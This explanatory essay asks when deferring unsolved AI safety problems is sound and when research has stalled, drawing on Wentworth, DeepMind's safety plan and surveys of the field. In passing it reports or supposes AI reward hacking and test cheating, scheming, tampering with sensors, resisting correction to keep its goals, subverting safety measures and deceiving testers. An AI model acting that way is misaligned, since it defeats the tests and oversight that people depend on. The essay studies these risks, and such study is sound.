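# Setting Aside Unsolved AI Safety Problems: Reasoned Deferral and Stalled Research

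## What it means to defer an unsolved AI safety problem

To defer an AI safety problem is to postpone work on it while still regarding it as open and worth solving. Some of the field's central problems have been open for more than a decade, and researchers have deferred several of them in the hope that later work, better instruments or AI systems themselves will make them easier. Scientists in every field defer problems, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether doing so in their own field is sound prioritisation or a way of avoiding the hard questions.

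The short definition of the field comes from *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper which adds that researchers often treat work that fits the definition as marginal or outside the field. Alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is the technical core of the field. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes the difficulty of alignment as the difficulty of proving an absence. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, whereas most AI researchers have to show that a system can do something. A success rate of 99.9% is not very reassuring if the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

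### The open problems

Five problems come up again and again in the debate over deferral.

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It is hard to guarantee because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a sufficiently capable system may have an incentive to preserve whatever goal it already has.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the developers intended. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that had no solution, according to company figures cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026).

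Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the report. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the core difficulty is sensor tampering, because if a system can interfere with the instruments people rely on, then in the extreme case nobody can detect that anything is wrong, and trial and error stops working.

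Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people to judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. The older essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that we need them because current techniques rely on human supervision, which becomes unreliable once models surpass their supervisors.

Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" to mean an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would make scheming much easier to detect, so deferring one safety problem can prolong the danger from another.

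### Three phases of the field

Before 2016, AI safety research was mostly theoretical. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed machines more intelligent than humans as a threat to human survival. Bostrom held that the outcomes could be so good or so bad that alignment research had to be done before such machines were built. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* points out that the pioneers started before deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) had taken off. The idea of corrigibility also dates from this period. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed what a corrigible agent would do, including repairing its own shutdown button if the button broke and staying open to correction as it changed.

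A second phase began in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It suited reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. It listed reward hacking, scalable oversight, unwanted side effects, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

The third phase began with large language models, which learn from large amounts of text. The same guide highlights GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, because it gained new abilities simply by being made bigger. Researchers now had capable general systems to experiment on, and they put much of their effort into constraining harmful behaviour and into interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which surveys this phase, says it mostly captures "legible work on legible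 problems", the kind of problems people can already write papers about. Such a survey may omit a problem that nobody yet knows how to write a paper about, even if nobody decided to leave it out.

The phases overlap, and people still work on questions from the first. Soares and colleagues framed the shutdown problem broadly. Thornley later narrowed it to designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and that don't try to prevent or cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) revises Thornley's version. Among other changes, it drops the requirement that an agent must not cause requests for its own shutdown, because it might be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

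### A definition, and its neighbours

Someone defers a problem when they postpone work on it for a reason they have stated, or could state if asked, while still considering it unsolved and important.

| Term | What happens | An everyday scientific example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Researchers postpone an open problem that they still think worth solving, for a reason they can state | A biologist freezes tissue samples because sequencing them costs too much this year |
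| Neglect | Nobody works on the problem, and nobody has decided to postpone it | No one studies the parasites of an obscure frog, and the question has never come up |
| Abandonment | Researchers give the problem up and do not intend to return | After repeated failed trials a company closes its search for a drug and discards the samples |
| Dissolution | The problem ceases to exist because researchers drop the assumptions that raised it | Physicists stop asking how fast the Earth moves through the aether once they no longer believe in an aether |
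| Substitution | Researchers work on an easier problem and go on speaking of it as the original one | A team cures a disease in mice and talks as if it had cured the disease in people |
| Stalled research | Work continues, or people say that it does, without getting closer to the problem | A group repeats the same survey of a shrinking bee population every year and learns nothing new about the cause |

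When researchers abandon a question, someone else could still answer it, whereas dissolving a question leaves nothing to answer. Physicists dropped the idea of the aether, a medium that their nineteenth-century predecessors thought light waves must travel through, after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. It would make no sense now to criticise anyone for not having measured the aether's properties. Stalled research is harder to recognise than abandonment or dissolution because it still has papers, students and conferences, and so looks active from outside.

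The first condition is hard to apply when experts disagree about whether a problem is open, as they may. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of values that meets the conditions for corrigibility under the paper's stated assumptions. A year later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still called building agents that obey legitimate authority but refuse malicious instructions an unsolved problem. The definition therefore depends on whether the person postponing the problem believes it is open. Someone who sets corrigibility aside because she thinks it is solved has not deferred it, even if she is wrong.

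Critics may find the third condition too generous. Wentworth imagines a newcomer to ELK who runs into sensor tampering, sees no way to make progress, recoils, and only afterwards finds a reason to do something easier. If she says that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard problem, she has deferred that problem under this definition, whatever her motives. She has also deferred it if she says openly that she is solving a simpler version because the full one has to wait, but this becomes substitution when she begins to talk as though the simpler version were the full one. If she never thinks about the gap between the two, that is neglect. Wentworth regards all such reasons as rationalisations, and some of them surely are. But motives are hard to observe, and a definition that included only good deferrals would make it impossible to ask which deferrals are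 good.

### The case of "future work"

Suppose a researcher proves that a shutdown mechanism works for a single AI system. She writes that the case of several interacting systems is "future work" and never returns to it. Did she defer that problem?

Readers can conclude little from the phrase alone, because it is easy to write. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was tiny and one person did all the coding, but the result fits authors' familiar habit of readily admitting gaps. Readers can infer almost nothing about anyone's plans from such an admission.

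A more useful test is what she could have told a colleague who asked, on the day she wrote the phrase, why the harder case had to wait. If nobody yet had workable mathematics for agents that reason about one another, she deferred the problem, even if she never came back to it, since somebody else may take it up. If she had only run out of pages, that justified leaving the case out of the paper but not out of the following year's work, so unless she had a better reason, the phrase was a polite label for neglect. If she privately thought the harder case hopeless and meant to do no more work on it, she abandoned it.

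A genuine deferral can also become neglect without anyone deciding on it. This happens when researchers set a problem aside because the mathematics it needs does not exist yet, and nobody returns to it once that mathematics is developed. Researchers can guard against this by naming in advance a return condition, an observation that would bring the problem back into active work. The definition of deferral does not require a return condition, though a sound deferral may.

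### What a problem can wait for

Researchers defer some problems because they expect a successor with more time or different training to take them over, as later authors took over corrigibility from Soares and colleagues. No event marks the end of such a deferral, so it is easy to forget.

Researchers defer other problems because they lack the theory, instrument, data or computing power needed to work on them. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reasoning, goals and agency are, the missing tool is often a concept. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note by a group in that field, describes many of its research problems as searches for definitions.

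A third possibility is to leave the problem for later AI systems to solve, which has few precedents in other sciences. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a typical plan. Developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, then confirm that the agents are not scheming. They use those agents to assemble the safety evidence for the next, more capable generation, and repeat the step. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility for the research. Somebody must then judge whether the agents' answers are right, which is again the problem of scalable oversight.

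Lastly, a problem can be deferred until a set decision point in a policy. A company might wait to decide what proof of safety it will require of a very capable model until tests show that some model has reached a specified level of ability. This sets when people must return to the question, but it does not ensure that they will have an answer by then.

"Defer" can also mean to trust someone's judgement over one's own, and this second meaning causes confusion in this literature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* uses it in describing a corrigible agent as one that "defers to legitimate principals", the people entitled to instruct it, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes robots with an incentive to "defer to human judgment". Some authors also use "deferring to AIs" to mean giving them the unsolved problems. From here on, deferral always means postponement, and handover means giving unsolved safety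 problems to AI systems to solve.

### Paradigms, and a field that may lack one

Whether a reason for waiting seems good depends partly on what a research community already agrees on. Such agreement is usually called a "paradigm", a word that Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the broad sense, a paradigm consists of the shared theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community uses to decide which problems to work on and how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he also used the word more narrowly, for the model solutions alone, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry or Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field. Scientists find new puzzles and ways of attacking them in these model solutions, and use them as the standard for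 judging the answers.

A young science has no such model. Kuhn called this its pre-paradigm period, when rival schools hold different theories, follow different procedures, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that followers of the other schools join it.

Many researchers call AI safety pre-paradigmatic for this reason. Dovetail applies the term to alignment as a whole because researchers have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on a cluster of problems. People use the label loosely. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* doubted that those who use it share a precise meaning, and suspected that most had never read Kuhn.

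In a mature science with a paradigm, people who take up a puzzle expect a reasonable chance of solving it with familiar methods, and their colleagues roughly agree on which problems are out of reach. (They may agree wrongly; Kuhn thought that scientists in such periods ignore awkward results where they can.) Alignment has no paradigm and lacks that agreement, so one school's sensible postponement looks to another like evasion. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm, but by the end of 2024 he declared the hope "basically dead", arguing that most researchers choose problems because they are easy. A reviewer of his essay replied that much of what he condemned was correct prioritisation by tractability, that is, by how much progress one can expect to make.

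### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Deferring an unsolved alignment problem is riskier than deferring most other problems. Astronomers can leave a question about the age of a distant star for thirty years without anyone coming to harm, but companies keep building and releasing the systems that alignment problems concern, and those systems improved quickly in 2025 and 2026.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that pace held, someone who deferred a problem for three years would return to systems that had made almost six years of progress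 at the earlier rate. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

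In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI similarly estimates that its AI agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from such numbers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam counters that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI systems do far worse on real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

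For deferred safety problems, what AI systems learn to do matters more than when they learn it. In November, METR tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Much of alignment research can't be checked this way, so AI systems could become dangerous well before they can help much with the problems people are leaving for them. Waiting might still be worthwhile if it brings better tools soon enough, and OpenAI, at least, reports 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January.

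Mistakes about when to wait are also harder to correct in alignment than in other fields. Physicists who misjudged a question could usually run another experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone has found the error.

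## How AI safety problems come to be set aside

A safety problem can be neglected for years without anyone deciding to postpone it. The people working on it may leave, switch to an easier problem, or make an assumption that removes the difficulty and never revisit that assumption. In other cases, researchers choose to postpone problems and publish a list of them. Companies and funders influence both through what they will pay for.

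### Who stays and who leaves

Sensible career decisions can leave a field with no one working on its hardest problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who each get a few months to try alignment research. Alice spends hers on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small results that anyone can see, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether those results make human survival any likelier.

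Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice was right about her prospects, and a funder who stops paying for work with no output isn't obviously making a mistake. But ELK has lost a researcher while debate has kept one, and if this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on whatever gives quick results. The field will then have neglected ELK through a series of career decisions, without anyone having decided to defer it.

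Wentworth calls the resulting pattern "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He admits that this kind of selection doesn't make the easy problems the wrong ones. His explanation also assumes, without arguing for it there, that most alignment researchers are in fact streetlighting. He says a proper argument would run to hundreds of pages, so he refers sceptics to earlier essays by himself and by Nate Soares.

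Alice and Bob are also invented, and the available counts do not support the example particularly well. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research lists nine outputs on extracting latent knowledge and six on debate, the opposite of what one would expect if researchers were leaving Alice's subject for Bob's. This is a weak test, because the lists are selective and the researchers working on latent knowledge are trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, which they can do without addressing sensor tampering.

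One reply to Wentworth is that he holds alignment to a standard that no field meets. A reviewer of his essay cites Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who remarked that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. This is probably true, and it weakens any complaint about the average alignment researcher. It is a weaker reply to the selection model. A field can tolerate a lot of weak work as long as some people make progress on the hard problems and can continue, and the model gives a reason to doubt that they will be able to.

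Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he thinks tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. He blames the shortage of such people on the effective altruism movement's student clubs, which have supplied many newcomers to alignment. The same reviewer thought that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that most of the essay was someone who likes physics-style research complaining about colleagues with other tastes.

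### Flinching from the hard part

Selection explains who remains in the field, but newcomers also choose easy problems before any selection has taken place. Wentworth proposes a psychological explanation, the "flinching away" model. His third imaginary researcher, Carol, is a newcomer who recoils from the problem of sensor tampering and finds her reasons afterwards. She may say that an easier version is still useful, that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one, or that the problem would be impossible without her simplifying assumption. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the gap between the two versions, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

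Wentworth expects that if someone argues Carol out of one reason, she will find another, so he sees little point in arguing about each one. This is the weakest part of his case, because a reason adopted in a hurry can still be a good one. For example, several organisations' official strategy is to leave the harder problem to AI systems, and people can check whether that is likely to work without knowing how Carol came to accept it.

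If flinching comes first, as the model proposes, people should change their arguments more readily than their research topics. Wentworth mentions a workshop that comes close to testing this, where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. According to his second-hand account, which gives no figures, they kept introducing a simplifying assumption and then insisting that the level was impossible without it. The analogy is also imperfect, because players know that a level has a solution. Nobody knows whether the unsimplified version of ELK has one, and Carol could be right to think it doesn't.

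Critics who call Carol's choice correct prioritisation can support their view with simple arithmetic. If a year's work has a one in a thousand chance of advancing ELK and a one in ten chance of advancing debate, ELK is the better use of the year only if an advance on it is worth more than a hundred times as much. But this assumes that progress on debate is valuable whether or not ELK is solved, which Wentworth doubts. He thinks the hard problems are bottlenecks, so if people die because nobody solved them, progress elsewhere won't have mattered. Much of the disagreement over streetlighting is about whether partial progress on safety adds up or is worth nothing until the remaining problems are solved.

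Another reviewer, who liked the essay better, objected to the idea that alignment researchers should always work backwards from one big problem. The reviewer argued that good researchers can follow their curiosity, because the field aims to develop a deep scientific understanding and not just to solve a problem that someone has set. This seems a good description of how science often works. But following curiosity also makes it harder to tell when a line of work has stalled, since there may be no agreed problem to measure its progress against.

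It isn't settled which alignment work counts as the easy option. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticizes Paul Christiano, one of the originators of ELK, for trying to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", so the essay predicts that progress in aligning such systems will come the same way. If this is right, it is the mathematical work that researchers pursue because it is convenient rather than because it is likely to solve the problem.

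### Assumptions that stay in place

Making a simplifying assumption, as Carol does, is also ordinary scientific method. Physics students can reasonably ignore friction because their teachers add it back the following year. A simplifying assumption sets a problem aside for good only if nobody removes it later.

The largest candidate in AI safety is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, in which companies train a model, look at its outputs, and train it further to improve them. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on this full time "in some sense", mostly in the companies' own training teams. For the method to be enough, Arb says, the model must, among other conditions, contain no process that pursues its own objective and have learned roughly human concepts. Deceiving people successfully at the first attempt must be hard, and progress must be fairly smooth. Training a model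 towards what its developers want must also steer it away from what they don't want.

There are about ten such assumptions. If they were independent and each was 90% likely to be true, all ten would hold only about 35% of the time. This isn't an estimate, because the assumptions surely aren't independent and the method might survive the failure of one or two. The list is Arb's reconstruction of the reasoning, and the companies' engineers might not recognise it. Still, the list shows how a large group of people can work on alignment every day without working on scheming, because the assumptions under which their work would be sufficient already exclude most of it.

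Researchers who work on AI control begin from the opposite assumption, that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work out of them. Arb lists 22 outputs on control for the year, as many as on any one part of iterative alignment and more than on most. One group may therefore keep an assumption that another never made, which is a respectable division of labour as long as both groups are large enough for their tasks. Group sizes can be very uneven, however. Arb estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how weaker models could supervise stronger ones.

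Researchers can also plan to test their own assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as a system that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It proposes "stress tests", in which one team tries to show that some assumption in the alignment plan is false. For example, the plan's method for overseeing very capable systems breaks each hard question down into easier ones that people should be able to judge. The paper acknowledges that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions, and says that researchers could model and correct the bias if it proves to be a problem in practice. This defers the problem, but stress tests give researchers some chance of noticing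 when they need to address it.

### What Google DeepMind leaves out, and why

The same paper is unusually explicit about its omissions. Shah and colleagues consider some of them outside the plan's scope, and others are risks they expect researchers to address in future.

| What they leave out | Treatment | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | Out of scope | Standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary |
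| Structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems | Out of scope | Each often needs its own remedy, such as new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply |
| Governance | Out of scope | It requires the engagement of wider society |
| Goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns and reasons in use | Deferred | Such reasoning currently looks much too weak to cause it |
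| AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) | Deferred | For the foreseeable future they expect AI systems to do AI research much as people do |
| New risks from superintelligence | Deferred | Nobody yet knows what capabilities it would have |
| How to respond if AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research | Deferred | The answer depends on what future systems are good at |

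Only the last four rows are deferrals in the sense used here. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and regard it as a job that a developer can't do alone. They do not propose to return to it when better evidence arrives.

Shah and colleagues' general argument for deferring starts from a dilemma. Severe harms require preparation before there is clear evidence of them, because waiting for that evidence could mean waiting until a catastrophe happens. But preparation based on thin evidence may be wasted or even counterproductive. For any given risk, researchers can either work on defences now or wait until more is known about the capabilities that would produce it. Waiting may reveal that the worry was unfounded, or what kind of defence is needed. Shah and colleagues choose to wait where nobody can yet foresee how the dangerous capability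 would arise.

Deferral is safe only if researchers see the capability coming. Here they rely on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI systems will not make large, sudden jumps in general ability if the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. Progress may still become very fast if AI systems take over much of the research, so they add a second condition, that people speed up safety research in parallel. They think this is likely in the near term, since AI systems can help with tasks common to safety and capabilities research, such as running experiments, but say it is hard to predict in the longer term. They also defer the question of what to do if safety research falls behind, the last item in the table, even though their other deferrals are safe only if it keeps up.

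Soares had rejected this kind of reasoning three years earlier. In his 2022 essay on how various plans miss the hard bits of alignment, he reviewed several researchers' proposals and argued that most passed over the central difficulty. He expected that at some point a system's abilities would generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour would not, so methods that had worked on weaker systems would fail when people most needed them. One position he criticised was a version of Shah's that he acknowledged was simplified.

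Shah and colleagues' work suggests the reply that developers can keep testing their methods as systems improve, and so find flawed assumptions that only show up at higher levels of ability. They grant that a single leap from today's chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete would very probably expose a major problem they had failed to foresee, but they don't think AI progresses that way. This answers part of what Soares said, though gradual progress in ability doesn't rule out a sudden loss of safety, since a system could begin to deceive its testers quite abruptly once it was able to. Testing would catch this only if the tests still worked on a deceptive system.

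Goal drift shows how quickly the evidence for deferring a problem can become outdated. A powerful enough system might reason its way to new concepts and find that its old goals no longer made sense, just as someone who had sworn to protect a friend's soul might not know what to do after they stopped believing in souls. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that this was still remote, for several reasons. An earlier forecast was that AI systems would lag behind people for a long time at learning how to learn. The ARC-AGI benchmark tested that skill with puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines. Current model designs also limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do.

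The benchmark no longer supports the conclusion. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Solving these puzzles doesn't by itself make a model prone to revising its goals, and the other grounds for the conclusion may still hold. Shah and colleagues said it was important to keep monitoring this ability so that people would notice when goal drift became more plausible. But they named no score or other result that would reopen the question, so whether to reopen it now is a matter of opinion.

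### Who pays, and for what

Company employees decided what went into DeepMind's plan, and Wentworth thinks that companies have a special reason to set hard problems aside. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy, and so consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's views, read loosely, sometimes permit it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything the thinker said. The story is another parable, but even the reviewer who disliked most of the essay agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to believe that alignment is easy.

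Shah and colleagues give a different reason for concentrating on methods that fit easily into current AI development. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, and want defences that developers could deploy at short notice. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. They recommend that people also invest in slower research, including agent foundations and formal methods, but their plan doesn't depend on it. An outsider can't easily tell this reasoning from self-interest, because a company short of time and a company that wanted cheap and useful safety work would choose much the same projects. Executives also may not be the ones choosing. Arb quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, since researchers work on what they like.

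Sociologists were studying how scientists choose problems long before alignment research had funding. In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Joan Fujimura argued that a problem becomes "do-able" when scientists can fit together three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider world of sponsors and colleagues. Do-ability in this sense depends on organisation as well as difficulty, so a hard problem with standard techniques, trained staff and a willing sponsor may be do-able when an easier one without them is not.

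Iterative alignment is about as do-able as a research problem gets. Researchers adjust a model and measure what it does, the companies already employ people who know how to do this, and they want better-behaved products anyway. For someone in agent foundations who is still looking for the right definition of an agent, it isn't clear what experiment to run, whom to hire, or what a sponsor would have to show for the money after a year. A problem like this can be set aside even if nobody is avoiding it because it is hard.

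*Undone Science* (2010), by Scott Frickel and colleagues, makes a more political argument. It defines undone science as research that is left unfunded, incomplete or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups think it worth doing. It focuses on who has the power to set the agenda and whose questions go unanswered as a result. Structural risks from AI fit this description better than ELK does. They would fall on people outside the companies, and DeepMind says they are hard for a developer to address, so those who worry about them will probably have to look elsewhere for funding.

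### Counting what gets studied

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for gaps in the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers that qualified into nine approaches. They found few or no papers on safety among interacting AI systems, on systems that are safe by design, or on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. They did not expect the companies' incentives to work on these areas to grow much. They could count only published papers, and a company may have good reasons to keep some safety work secret.

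Two of the gaps look smaller now. For the year to November 2025, Arb lists 24 outputs on theory and tools for aligning multiple AI systems and 17 on emergent misalignment, a newly discovered effect in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it misbehave much more widely. This effect gives researchers misaligned models to study. Arb counts everyone's work, not only the companies', so the companies themselves may have done little to close the gaps. Arb's named backers of the multi-agent tools include DeepMind and two non-profit funders, Coefficient Giving and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Frickel and colleagues' work gave some reason to expect that outside money would be involved.

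Arb's annual review is the broadest count of the field. Its compilers searched papers, forums and a year of Twitter posts, filtered the results with a language model's help, checked them by hand, and grouped some 800 links under about 70 research agendas. The previous edition had about 300 links and the one before it about 200. These totals are a poor measure of growth because the compilers also searched more thoroughly. They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year.

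Arb also guessed which of thirteen core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. It linked 29 agendas to the danger that goals learned in training will generalise wrongly to new situations, 26 to the ability of a superintelligence to fool human supervisors, 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to corrigibility. It linked only one to the worry that any action strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe might itself need dangerous capabilities, and none to the worry that the necessary plans would be too complex for people to check.

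A low position on this list doesn't necessarily mean that the field has set a problem aside. Only three agendas address the danger that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, but that is surely mainly because the review leaves out policy research, where most work on that danger belongs. The zero is also doubtful, because many of the 26 agendas on fooling human supervisors are also about helping people check what they can't easily understand. The list also gives an agenda with two people the same weight as one with five hundred.

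The classifications are rough. After *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) appeared, a researcher at Dovetail wrote that one of the problems listed under his agenda did not belong there. He added that he wasn't trying to solve most of the others either, but to understand them well enough for people to avoid or postpone them, or for other researchers to solve them. In the 2025 edition, which includes AE Studio's work, someone from that company found three real links under titles that seemed to be invented, and a citation of a published critique that did not seem to exist. Arb acknowledges that its compilers are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

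Arb moves agendas it knows to be inactive into a section called the "graveyard", and separately lists groups that are still active but published nothing that year. The graveyard shows which agendas people stopped working on, but not whether they intended to return. To find out how often researchers return to what they once called future work, someone would have to identify papers that used the phrase and track their authors' later work year by year.

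## When waiting for better tools pays

Someone who postpones a problem until the tools improve is betting that better tools will save more time than the wait takes. The outcome depends on how long the work would take today and how fast the tools are improving. In the simplest case, a short calculation shows whether waiting saves time.

### A late start on a faster computer

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) works out when someone with a fixed budget should buy a computer and start a long job on it. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It assumes a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

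Suppose a job would take N months on today's computer. After a wait of s months, the computers on sale are 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job itself takes N·2^(−s/18) months. Counting from today, it ends at

T(s) = s + N·2^(−s/18).

Each month of waiting adds one month to the first term and shrinks the second, at first by about N/26 months (18/ln 2 is roughly 26). Waiting helps only if N is greater than 26, and a shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once. Gottbrath and colleagues found this threshold reassuring, because without it waiting would always help and nobody would ever get anything done.

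With a longer job, the best moment to start is when one more month of waiting would save exactly one month of computing. That happens when the job has shrunk to 26 months, which gives a best wait of

s* = 26·ln(N/26).

In their example, the job would take 41.2 months on today's computer. The best wait is 12 months, by which time computers are about 1.6 times as fast. The job then takes 26 months and ends at about month 38, a little over three months sooner than if it had started at once. The gain is small, but the researcher has also had a free year. Waiting too long does less damage than one might expect. Someone with a 40-month job could spend two years at the beach, buy a computer, and still finish at about the same time as a colleague who had started immediately.

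In *Simulations*, a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, Frenkel (2012) presents the same calculation as a race between two research groups, one that starts now and one that waits. He concedes that it is somewhat unrealistic to assume the first group never upgrades its computer, and he warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. He also notes that a scientist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict quite accurately how large today's simulations would be, but not to predict the new algorithms. Some of those algorithms brought even greater gains in speed, and others made new kinds of calculation possible. The model is therefore of limited use to AI safety researchers, because it applies to a tool that exists and is steadily getting faster, while some of their problems require an idea that nobody has had yet.

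### How fast AI tools are improving

Applying the model to research done with AI tools requires a doubling time for AI. The usual candidate is the doubling time of the task horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, in terms of the time a skilled person needs for the same task.

Several estimates put the doubling time near four months. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that METR's horizon for software tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave "roughly every four months", compared with an earlier trend of seven. In January, METR (2026) had estimated 131 days for the period since 2023, using the horizon at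 a 50% success rate. Its older set of tasks had given 165 days.

Estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks vary more. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models then exceeded the faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

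All these numbers are uncertain. AISI had only six tasks lasting eight hours or more, and stresses that a curve fitted to past results does not predict future ones. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, but could not settle on a precise growth rate.

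A more serious difficulty is that a system able to do tasks twice as long does not necessarily let people do research twice as fast. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as before they had coding agents. That does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that the increase at least doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

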